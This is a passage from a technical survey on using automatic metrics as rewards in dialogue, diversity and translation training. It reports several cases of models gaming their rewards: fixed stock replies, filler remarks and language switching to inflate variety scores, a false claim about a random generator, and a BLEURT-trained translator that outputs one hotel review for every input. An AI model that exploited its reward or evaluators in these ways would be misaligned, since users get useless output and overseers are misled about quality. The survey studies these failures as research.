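| ROUGE | 0.124 | 0.054 | −0.083 |
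| METEOR | 0.189 | 0.063 | not reported |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.226 | −0.139 | not reported |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.948 | 0.955 | not applicable |

No metric correlated significantly with the ratings on the Ubuntu data. BLEU seemed to do somewhat better on Twitter, but mostly because every reply in the data began with a marker showing who was speaking, and BLEU counted these markers as matching words. When Lowe and colleagues removed them, almost all the significant correlation disappeared.

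With only 100 replies per dataset, a true correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily go unnoticed. But Lowe and colleagues also collected ratings for 4,104 new replies, and the correlation with those ratings was 0.039 for BLEU-2 and 0.062 for ROUGE. The test was also easy in a sense, since the replies ranged from random lines to human writing, and a metric used as a reward has to make finer distinctions.

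Liu and colleagues also warn that a significant difference between two systems in a results table doesn't show that the metric measures quality. The embedding metrics separated some dialogue models by wide, statistically significant margins, even on the Ubuntu data, where they had no significant correlation with human ratings.

### Three rewards for a chatbot

Chatbots trained on next-word prediction tended to say "I don't know" to everything, because that reply is common in the data and fits almost any message. Two such chatbots talking to each other soon got stuck in a loop. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) wrote a reward that used no reference replies and was based on the properties they thought a good turn should have.

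Suppose speaker A says $a$, speaker B replies $b$, and A's next turn is $y$. The first part of the reward, ease of answering, is

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log P(s \mid y)$$

where $S$ is a hand-written list of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea," and $N_s$ is the number of tokens in reply $s$. $P$ is the probability under an older chatbot that stays fixed during training. The reward is high if the older chatbot would be unlikely to answer $y$ with something dull.

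The second part, information flow, discourages a speaker from repeating itself:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos\big(h(a), h(y)\big)$$

Here $h$ maps a turn to a vector, and the cosine is close to 1 when two turns are similar. A cosine of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.11, a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a cosine of 0.1 gives 2.30. The reward rises as the speaker's turns become less related, which could encourage the model to change the subject.

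The third part, coherence, pulls the other way:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_y}\log P(y \mid a, b) + \frac{1}{N_b}\log P_{\text{back}}(b \mid y)$$

The first term is high when $y$ is a likely reply to the conversation so far. The second uses a model trained in reverse, to predict the previous message from the reply. "I don't know" scores low on this term because it could follow almost anything. The total reward is $0.25r_1 + 0.25r_2 + 0.5r_3$.

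Training had several stages:

1. Train a chatbot on next-word prediction, using about 80 million pairs of messages and replies from film subtitles.
2. Use reinforcement learning to raise the coherence score alone. The result is the starting point for the last stage.
3. Give an opening message to one of two simulated speakers and let them take turns. Score each turn with the full reward and update the policy to raise the total over the conversation. Start with two turns and work up to five.

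The last stage can reward a turn for what happens later in the conversation. "I'm 16" answers a question about age, but "I'm 16, why are you asking?" also gives the other speaker something to respond to.

The main baseline, the mutual information model, takes a list of likely replies from an ordinary next-word chatbot and reorders them using the reverse model, without reinforcement learning.

### A stopping rule that resembles the reward

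Li and colleagues used two automated evaluation measures, the length of a simulated conversation and variety in wording. They ran conversations from 1,000 opening messages, with a limit of seven turns. A conversation ended early if a speaker produced a dull reply or if two consecutive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words.

These rules closely resemble two parts of the reward:

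| Part of the reward | Weight | Related stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering | 0.25 | A speaker gives a dull reply |
| Information flow | 0.25 | A speaker nearly repeats its last turn |
| Coherence | 0.5 | None |

The stopping rule also uses a list of eight dull phrases. Li and colleagues do not say whether this is the same list as in the reward, but it makes little difference. They argue that a model less likely to produce the listed replies will also be less likely to produce other dull ones. If they are right, training against one list would also improve the score on another.

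The average dialogue length rose from 2.68 turns with next-word prediction to 3.40 with the mutual information model and 4.48 with the full reward. If every turn has the same chance of triggering a stopping rule, an average of 3.40 turns corresponds to a chance of about 26% per turn, and 4.48 to about 15%. The length score therefore measures how well the model avoids the two faults that trigger the stopping rules, and training penalized faults closely related to both.

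The circularity is only partial. The reward uses probabilities and vectors, while the stopping rules match words and phrases, so the model had to change what it wrote to get a longer conversation. Coherence has half the weight in the reward but does not directly affect the length score. This reduces the circularity, but it also means that a conversation can score well without making sense. In one of the paper's examples, the two speakers keep asking each other's name and age and giving the same answers, "Daniel" and "Twelve." Each speaker's next turn differs from their last, so the repetition rule does not apply, and the conversation could run to the limit. Li and colleagues also report that the model sometimes drifts to a less relevant topic.

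As a check outside this loop, human judges compared the new model with the mutual information model on 500 single replies for each of the first two questions and on 200 simulated five-turn conversations for the third. Three people judged each item.

| Question | New model better | Mutual information model better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better overall? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
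| Which conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

For single replies, the gain in overall quality was small, and the paper does not count it as significant. The gain in ease of answering was much larger, which suggests that $r_1$ did capture that property. The largest gain was in the quality of whole conversations. The examples help explain why. In one of them, the older model's two speakers say "See you later" to each other four times in a row.

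However, the judges in this test read conversations between two simulated speakers, and no one talked to the chatbot directly. A model that avoids loops when talking to itself may have less of an advantage with a person, who would probably break the loop anyway.

Li and colleagues didn't use BLEU for evaluation, but they report in a footnote that the new model scored 1.28 and the mutual information model 1.44. A team relying on BLEU would have chosen the mutual information model, whose conversations people liked less.

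### Metrics learned from ratings of replies

Liu and colleagues suggested that a metric for dialogue might have to learn from human ratings. The next year, several of the same researchers built one, called ADEM. It turns the conversation so far, the human-written reference and the reply into vectors $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{c}^\top M\hat{\mathbf{r}} + \mathbf{r}^\top N\hat{\mathbf{r}} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

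where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that keep the scores roughly between 1 and 5. Training adjusts the matrices $M$ and $N$ so that the scores match human ratings. A reply scores well if its vector fits the conversation, the reference or both.

On 616 test replies, ADEM's correlation with human ratings was 0.436, compared with 0.120 for BLEU-2. When Lowe and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the four sources of replies (three models and humans), ADEM's correlation was 0.954, but this is based on only four data points.

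They also retrained ADEM four times, each time leaving out the replies from one source and then testing it on those replies. This test matters more for reinforcement learning, because a policy in training is always a new source. The average correlation fell to 0.130, and for one model's replies it was only 0.027. Some of the drop is expected, because replies from a single source vary less in quality.

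Lowe and colleagues also expected ADEM to overrate generic replies. Human raters often score such replies highly because generic replies suit many conversations, and a metric trained on those ratings will learn to do the same.

Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, found more basic problems. ADEM gave an average score of 2.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.34, to Twitter replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average. Reversing the order of the words left the average at 2.75, and repeating the conversation back as the reply raised it to 3.03. The reply "fantastic! how are you?" averaged 3.18 and scored higher than the human reply in 87% of conversations.

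Part of the explanation is in the formula. Once the conversation and reference are fixed, the score is a linear function of the reply's vector:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{a}^\top\hat{\mathbf{r}} - b$$

If two different replies both score well, any reply whose vector lies between theirs must score well too, even if it is nonsense. This property is awkward in dialogue, where good replies can be very different.

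Sai and colleagues then scored about 470,000 real Twitter replies for each conversation and kept the one with the highest ADEM score, much as a system picks the best of many candidates. The selected replies averaged 3.93, well above the good human replies. When people rated 250 of the replies that ADEM had scored highest, the average was 1.9. For one conversation about getting over a cold, a top-scoring reply offered an autographed item for sale. Selection alone made the metric useless, since nobody had trained a model on ADEM here.

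Later learned metrics did no better as rewards. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) used several of them to train Blenderbot, an open-domain chatbot. The metrics had all correlated reasonably well with human ratings beforehand, but the trained policies typically ended up copying the conversation, filling in a template or giving one fixed reply to everything. One learned to answer every message with "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" The metric gave this reply an average score of 0.333, compared with 0.264 for human replies. Deriu and colleagues designed the training to expose weaknesses and kept the highest-scoring of ten runs, so the failures might be less extreme in an ordinary project.

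### Rewards from people's reactions

Another way to avoid judging the reply itself is to look at how the other person responds. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 chatbots online and recorded 14,232 pairs of messages and replies from conversations with people. They then trained new chatbots on the recordings, using a weighted sum of seven signals as the reward:

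| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| The chatbot asks a question | 0.157 |
| The user laughs (occurrences of "ha") | 0.153 |
| The user writes more words | 0.148 |
| The user's message has positive sentiment | 0.142 |
| Sentiment improves during the conversation | 0.142 |
| The reply is similar in meaning to the user's message | 0.138 |
| The conversation is long | 0.120 |

The chatbot could earn the first signal without any help from the user, because half the credit was for a question word and half for a question mark. Without a KL penalty, it learned to ask a question at every turn and to use the maximum of 30 tokens, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote more normal sentences and became noticeably polite and cheerful.

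Jaques and colleagues recruited 90 people to chat with the new models and rate them. On a sum of five 7-point ratings, the best model with a KL penalty scored 14.67 and the basic model without one scored 11.91. They also calculated how much user-dependent reward each chatbot earned in these conversations. This measure overlaps with the training reward, but it is less circular than PUP's use of its own reward because it depends on how new people behaved.

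In the most important comparison, which is in a footnote, the trained chatbots drew more positive reactions from people than the starting model did, but their quality ratings were no better.

In a follow-up study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) chose their reward signals more carefully. They collected about 46,000 pairs of messages and replies, and users could vote individual replies up or down. They calculated 30 possible rewards and kept those that matched the votes. They dropped conversation length, for instance, because it was no higher for replies that people liked. Then 80 new people talked to the trained chatbots for at least six turns.

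| Model | Reward from users' reactions | Quality (1 to 7) | Sum of five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.04 | 2.65 | 16.03 |
| Basic reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 1.30 | 8.70 |
| KL penalty, first version | 0.10 | 2.23 | 12.18 |
| KL penalty, second version | 0.25 | 1.98 | 11.30 |

The reward is measured in standard deviations from the average. Of these four models, the starting model earned the least reward but received the best ratings. Two other reinforcement learning methods did worse than the starting model on both reward and ratings. The gap between the summed ratings of 16.03 (margin of error 1.93) and 11.30 (margin of error 1.63) is unlikely to be chance.

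The argument from validation fails here. The researchers had checked their signals against people's votes, but the signals stopped tracking people's opinions once a chatbot had learned to produce them. In one conversation, the chatbot wished the user a great day, and the user replied, "oh thank you that's very sweet of you." The positive sentiment was genuine as far as anyone can tell, but the chatbot next said it was excited to meet new people. A polite user can respond warmly to a chatbot and still give it a low rating afterward.

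Jaques and colleagues think the limited data pushed the models toward a narrow range of rewarded conversations, since the largest gap in the ratings was for diversity. In a separate test of single rewards, the chatbot trained to avoid repetition had the highest total, 15.48, about level with the starting model.

### Simulated users and LLM judges

Conversations with real people are slow to collect, so a developer may have a large language model play the user and another program judge the conversation. The score then depends on both of them:

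$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}\big(D(\pi, U)\big)$$

where $D(\pi, U)$ is the conversation between chatbot $\pi$ and simulated user $U$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the judge. Changing the judge removes only one source of circularity. Suppose the simulated user accepts any confident answer and thanks the chatbot for it. A chatbot trained with this user can learn to sound confident, and a new judge will then see a series of conversations in which the user seems satisfied. Testing with the same simulated user would miss the problem, while a real person might object.

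Several projects from 2026 also use reinforcement learning to try to make simulated users more realistic. The question of whether the reward measures quality then applies to the simulated user as well as the chatbot.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an LLM judge to reward simulated messages according to how hard they are to distinguish from what the real user might have written, given that user's history. They tested the method on chatbot conversations and Reddit discussions, where it outperformed the alternatives in both LLM and human evaluations. The human result is stronger evidence because an LLM judge also supplied the reward.

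*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports the opposite outcome with a different judge. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but comparison with real conversations showed that the models did not become better at predicting what people had said. They wrote long, overly accommodating messages full of unnecessary affirmations, while the human messages were short and specific to the situation. LLM judges can therefore work as rewards for this task, but their scores can rise whether or not the models improve.

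Other designs limit what a general-purpose judge decides. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) considers LLM judges unsuitable for deciding whether a message sounds human, and uses a network trained to tell real users from simulated ones. An LLM judge checks whether the simulated user has covered the task. The combined reward is

$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

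The quality score is 0 or 1, so a conversation that fails the basic checks gets no reward, however natural it sounds. The judge has a more detailed description of the task than the simulated user does, presumably so that the simulated user can't get the coverage reward by copying its instructions. *MUSE* (2026), a system that simulates Chinese-speaking users, replaces the general-purpose judge with a reward model trained for the purpose, on the grounds that general judges are expensive and unstable. This model scores each message for human likeness, consistency with the user's profile and coherence. In both systems, programs supply the entire training reward, so comparing the finished simulator with real users is especially important.

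*ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses simulated users for evaluation instead of training. Its agent scores depend on the simulated user behaving reasonably, so *ToolTurns* tests this separately. With the agent held fixed, another LLM judge scored the simulated user on seven dimensions. The paper also compares the simulated conversations with human-written ones and reports a blind study in which people assessed revised versions of the simulated user's messages. Without such checks, a fault in the simulated user could be mistaken for a difference between two agents.

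## Does optimising a quality score make text less varied?

Metrics usually score one text at a time, so a high score doesn't show whether a model's outputs differ from one another. Researchers call variation among outputs "diversity", but they also use the word for how far a paraphrase departs from its input, which PUP's reward measured. A model's outputs can be very diverse in one sense and not at all in the other.

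### Two properties with one name

Suppose two chatbots each answer three customers.

| Customer's message | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| where is my parcel | thanks for getting in touch | where is my parcel |
| can i change my address | thanks for getting in touch | can i change my address |
| do you ship to france | thanks for getting in touch | do you ship to france |

Models A and B are both useless to the customers. Model A's replies share no words with the messages, so they differ from the input as much as possible, but they are all the same. Model B copies its input, so its outputs don't differ from the input at all, though they vary as much as the messages do.

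Model B gets its variety from having many inputs. Near-copies of a sentence are also close to each other, so a paraphraser has to change the sentence somewhat to offer several distinct versions of it. But changing it a lot doesn't guarantee variety, because the paraphraser can produce the same very different version every time.

Two common measures of variety count words. Distinct-n, which goes back to Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, is

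$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word runs}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word runs}}$$

*Texygen* (2018), a toolkit for testing text generators, introduced self-BLEU, which scores each output with BLEU, using all the other outputs as references, and averages the results:

$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\ \{y_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

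A lower self-BLEU means more variety. Model A wrote 15 words, 5 of them distinct, and 12 pairs of neighboring words, 4 of them distinct. Model B wrote 14 words and repeated only "my."

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 13/14 = 0.93 |
| Distinct-2 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 11/11 = 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU, runs of up to two words | 1 | 0 |

These scores depend on how they are calculated. If we calculated distinct-1 within each reply and then averaged, Model A would score a perfect 1, because no single reply repeats a word. Distinct-1 calculated over all replies together falls as the amount of text grows, since even a good writer reuses common words, so a fair comparison needs equal amounts of text. Both measures also give excellent scores to random words. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, cites reports that self-BLEU is poor at detecting mode collapse,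 in which a model produces only a few of its possible outputs.

### Why maximizing a score concentrates probability

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which equals the highest score only if the policy gives all its probability to the top-scoring text or divides it among texts tied for the top score.

Suppose three replies score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78. A policy that uses them equally often has an average reward of 0.79. To reach the maximum of 0.80, it must always give the first reply. That reply's lead of 0.01 is probably smaller than the metric's error, but the optimal policy is the same as it would be with a lead of 0.5. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) says that plain reward maximization unavoidably leads to this kind of collapse.

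The metric's errors make this worse. As in the best-of-20 example, the top-scoring text is likely to be one that the metric overrates, and a policy that always produces it repeats the same mistake for every user. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by replacing the single reward with a distribution over possible rewards and evaluating sets of outputs, so that it makes sense to offer several different texts when the best one is unknown.

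Ties don't guarantee variety either. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized learner with no sampling noise. If $p_i$ is the probability of output $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose two good replies each have a reward of 1, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a bad reply has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both good replies have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is (0.5 × 0.2) − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.04, so the more common reply pulls further ahead of the equally good one. This drift slows as the bad reply disappears, because both advantages shrink toward zero.

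A KL penalty changes the optimum. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best policy, as *SuperHF* (2023) writes it, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every text that the starting model could write keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a model trained with a KL penalty cannot collapse.

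The KL penalty preserves variety only in a formal sense. Suppose two texts are equally likely under the starting model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, the higher-reward text becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so users will almost never see the other. If the rewards are equal, the two texts keep the ratio they had in the starting model, so the penalty can't restore variety that the starting model had already lost. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* identifies weak penalties and equal rewards as common settings that lead to concentration. A stronger penalty preserves more variety but gives up some of the reward.

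### Peaked distributions in translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) measured this concentration in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German-to-English model with REINFORCE to raise BLEU and compared its next-token probabilities before and after. The average entropy, which is lower when a few tokens hold most of the probability, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

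Training with REINFORCE can concentrate probability on tokens that the model already considers likely, which is called the peakiness effect. REINFORCE can reinforce only the tokens it samples, and it mostly samples likely ones. Without a baseline that makes some rewards negative, each sampled token becomes more likely still. In a simulation with realistic starting probabilities, the correct token became the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most likely. In the real model, the correct token started in fourth place or lower about half the time.

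Choshen and colleagues then repeated the translation experiment with a reward of 1 for every output. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.72, almost the same as the 30.73 reached with the real reward. They suspect that at least part of the gain in such experiments comes from the model's sharper output distribution. If so, a rise in BLEU after training on BLEU does not show that the model learned from the reward.

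In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied with a wider set of experiments. They further trained two models on IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks. One had already been trained on the same collection, and the other on a different kind of text.

| Further training | BLEU, familiar text | BLEU, new kind of text | Rise in probability of the top token, new kind of text |
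|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 | none |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

On the new kind of text, the constant reward produced the most peaked distribution but didn't improve the score. Kiegeland and Kreutzer report that its scores got worse at the normal learning rate, so the 20.35 is presumably the starting model's score. A lower learning rate raised the score by only 0.09. The real reward raised it by between 2 and 7 points, which peakiness can't explain.

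On familiar text, even the best method gained only about half a point, close to the 0.42 that Choshen and colleagues found. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that a constant reward did about as well as a real one in the earlier study because the model had little left to learn from that data.

The reply is convincing about the cause of the larger gains, but its results also confirm the peakiness, since every method in the table made the top token more likely in both settings. Both studies rely on next-token probabilities and on BLEU, which was the reward, so neither shows directly how much less varied the finished translations became. The loss of variety might not matter to someone who needs one good translation, but it matters much more to a company that wants ten versions of a stock reply.

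### Comparing models at more than one setting

Changing a language model's temperature makes its output more or less varied without training it. The model divides its raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one.

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues showed in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) how a loss of variety can make an evaluation misleading. They studied systems in which a second network tries to tell generated text from human text and, in most cases, supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. Many papers had reported that such systems wrote better sentences than ordinary next-word models, but most had measured only quality.

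In one standard test, a fixed network produces the training data, and generated sentences get lower (better) scores the more probable they are under that network. The best published adversarial system scored 6.91 and an ordinary next-word model scored 9.40. When Caccia and colleagues lowered the ordinary model's temperature to 0.4, it scored 5.50. At 0.001 it scored 4.58, the best result, but produced the same sequence over and over.

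Measuring variety as well doesn't settle the matter if each model appears at only one temperature. These are scores for news sentences, using runs of up to five words:

| Source of the sentences | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Next-word model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

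The next-word model beats LeakGAN on both quality and variety. SeqGAN has lower quality than the next-word model but more variety, so this comparison can't rank those two. Caccia and colleagues therefore generate text at many temperatures and plot quality against variety. A model is better if it has higher quality at the same level of variety, and the next-word model beats all the adversarial systems across the whole range.

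The same test applies to any model trained on a metric. If training has only moved the model along its original quality-diversity curve, lowering the sampling temperature would have had the same effect without the extra training.

However, the curve is only as reliable as the two metrics it plots. Caccia and colleagues found that the next-word model wrote consistently good sentences only when its BLEU score was about twice that of real news, which makes BLEU a doubtful measure of quality here. In *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), a newer adversarial system did slightly better than a next-word model on one measure of the trade-off, but the next-word model appeared more diverse on another pair of measures.

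### Adding variety to the reward

If a quality reward concentrates probability on a few outputs, a developer can also reward variety. Sinha and colleagues divide each sample's reward by the share of its group that reached the same outcome. In a grid with four equally good goals, ordinary GRPO settled on one goal, while the modified version found all four. The method needs a rule for deciding when two outcomes are the same, which is easy to write for squares on a grid but much harder for texts, since they may say the same thing in different words.

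Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, train a classifier to make that decision. Their method, DARLING, samples eight answers to a prompt and gives answer $y_i$ the reward

$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(x, y_i) = r(x, y_i) \times \text{(share of the other answers that differ from } y_i\text{)}$$

where $r$ is the score from a reward model. Suppose a user asks where to buy a wallet and four answers, all with a quality of 0.9, name Amazon, Amazon, Fossil and Bellroy. With quality alone, the four would have equal rewards and training would change nothing. With DARLING, each Amazon answer differs from two of the other three and earns 0.6, while Fossil and Bellroy earn 0.9. Multiplying the scores keeps nonsense from earning much, but a unique answer with a quality of only 0.65 would still beat the repeated ones.

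Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with those of an older model on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The researchers counted different answers using NoveltyBench, a benchmark for variety.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Different answers per prompt | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| 8B, quality reward only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
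| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| 70B, before training | 44.6% | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| 70B, quality reward only | 73.3% | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 | 95.3% |

Training on quality alone cut the smaller model's number of different answers by more than half, but barely changed distinct-4, which measures variety by counting word sequences. In the larger model, the number of different answers also fell, but distinct-4 rose. A team that relied only on counting word sequences would have missed the loss of variety in the smaller model and reported an improvement in the larger one.

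DARLING scored best on every measure in the table, but the measure of variety used to evaluate it is closely related to the one used as its training reward. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on human judgments collected for NoveltyBench, and NoveltyBench's own classifier was trained on the same collection. The two are separate networks, which match human judgments 78% and 79% of the time, but they may well make many of the same mistakes.

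Competition mathematics is a more independent test, because a program can verify the answers. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with DARLING instead of a correctness reward alone raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt from 23.4% to 26.9%, and the share solved at least once in 128 attempts from 53.4% to 61.0%. A model that repeated one approach would gain little from extra attempts, so this suggests that the added variety was useful. Li and colleagues also varied the temperature, and DARLING gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than quality-only training for both Llama models.

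The paper's examples are less reassuring. In a real version of the wallet question, the user asked for one store and no explanation. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it named Fossil, Bellroy (twice) and Coach, but added a long justification each time. When told to pick a number, the original model always chose 53. The trained model chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, but three of the four answers falsely attributed the number to a cryptographic random number generator. A classifier can treat two identical answers as different because their explanations differ, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from this.

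### How models game a variety reward

Li and colleagues produced a clearer case by replacing the classifier with a new variety score, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer to the same prompt. On ordinary prompts, quality held up, but the count of different answers was only 3.59. In mathematics, single-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, slightly below training on correctness alone. The model had learned to switch languages or to add remarks after the solution about how hard the problem was. These remarks contained many new word sequences but did not improve the answer. In one case, the model finished a geometry problem and then discussed what it had learned and how it would rate itself.

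Later designs try to prevent this by rewarding variety only when quality is high enough. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards stories for using different named entities, such as people and places, but withholds the reward below a quality threshold. This should stop a model from listing rare names in a bad story, but the model might still tell one acceptable story many times with new names.

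*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each prompt, based on how a reward model scored the starting model's answers. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, under instructions such as "You are role 1." An answer that passes the threshold earns more reward the further its sentence embedding is from that of the most similar of the other five. Using the distance to the nearest answer instead of the average distance prevents one unusual answer from making the whole group look varied.

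The threshold was not enough by itself, so the researchers also penalized long answers and answers in the wrong language. They report that quality sometimes dropped without the language penalty because the model mixed languages. When they added the quality and variety scores instead of using a threshold, the result depended heavily on the weights. A low weight on variety gave a modest gain, and high weights damaged accuracy.

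With reasoning turned off, the final version of Qwen3-8B raised average embedding distance on a set of open-ended prompts from 0.132 to 0.482. Its variety score from a separately trained classifier also rose, from 0.400 to 0.472, but that classifier uses sentence embeddings too, so both measures are fairly similar to the reward. In a simpler test that doesn't depend on embeddings, the trained model named 40 different shades in 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue," while the original named about 18.

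The researchers say that quality improved at the same time, citing a rise in average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 62.9% to 73.2%. However, they ran those benchmarks with the model in its ordinary single-answer mode, without a role number. When they scored the varied answers, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 on NoveltyBench but fell slightly on two tests of scientific ideas. With reasoning turned on, embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

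In another of the paper's examples, the prompt is to name a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus* and *The Night Tiger*. All of them exist, but few readers would expect to find *The Night Fire*, a crime novel, on many such lists. A different title can increase the distance between answers whether or not the book fits the question.

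## How trained models find text that a learned metric overrates

The models in the last two studies got part of their variety reward from answers that few users would want. Quality metrics can also give high scores to such text. A learned metric such as BLEURT predicts human ratings well for text that resembles its training data. But reinforcement learning moves a model's outputs toward whatever scores highest, which may be text unlike anything the raters saw.

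### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose we sort a model's outputs into types, such as ordinary translations, very long translations and translations into the wrong language. The metric's overall rate of overrating is then

$$E = \sum_k P(k)\,\varepsilon(k)$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of outputs that belong to type $k$, and $\varepsilon(k)$ is how often the metric overrates that type. A developer who tests the metric on existing outputs will get a low $E$ if the metric handles the common types well. Training leaves $\varepsilon(k)$ alone, because the metric stays fixed, but it changes $P(k)$ in favor of the types that score highest.

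Training on a metric can make a rare kind of bad text common. Suppose the starting model writes such text once in 10,000 outputs, and the metric gives it 0.9 and everything else 0.6. A test set of 3,000 outputs has a 74% chance of containing no example of it. If we then train the model on the metric with a KL penalty of weight 0.03, the best policy under that penalty multiplies the odds of the bad text by $e^{0.3/0.03}$, or about 22,000, where 0.3 is the score difference. The bad text then makes up 69% of that policy's output.

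### Six translation metrics as rewards

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* shows this happening with real metrics. The researchers trained ordinary translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then used minimum risk training to raise one metric at a time and recorded how the others changed.

The six metrics were BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET, BARTScore and UniTE. BARTScore scores a text by its probability under a language model called BART. UniTE is a learned metric that uses the same underlying language model as COMET. For each reward, the researchers kept the version of the translation model that scored highest on that reward. These are the changes for English to German:

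| Reward | Reward's own score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +13% |
| UniTE (comparing with the reference only) | +19% | −32% | −12% | +3% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative. Training on BLEU changed nothing because the researchers had already used BLEU to choose the starting model.

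Training with BLEURT as the reward raised the BLEURT score by 15% but lowered BLEU from 28.4 to zero. The trained model gave the same German translation for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. This translation reads like a hotel review, praises the location and the staff twice, and contains the nonword "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "help-helpful"). A second version, which differs by one capital letter, appeared 386 times, so the two make up 36% of the output.

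BLEURT scores a translation by comparing it with a human reference. The researchers call a one-sentence hotel review a universal translation because it scores well whatever the reference is. The review scored 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against the letter "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you," although it is unrelated to all three.

They also measured how varied the translations were, using entropy:

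$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the output taken up by sentence $i$. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55, the maximum for 3,003 sentences that are all different. The BLEURT-trained model's output had an entropy of 6.58, which is what 96 equally common sentences would give.

BLEURT did not fail in every direction:

| Direction | Change in BLEURT (the reward) | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
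|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% |
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
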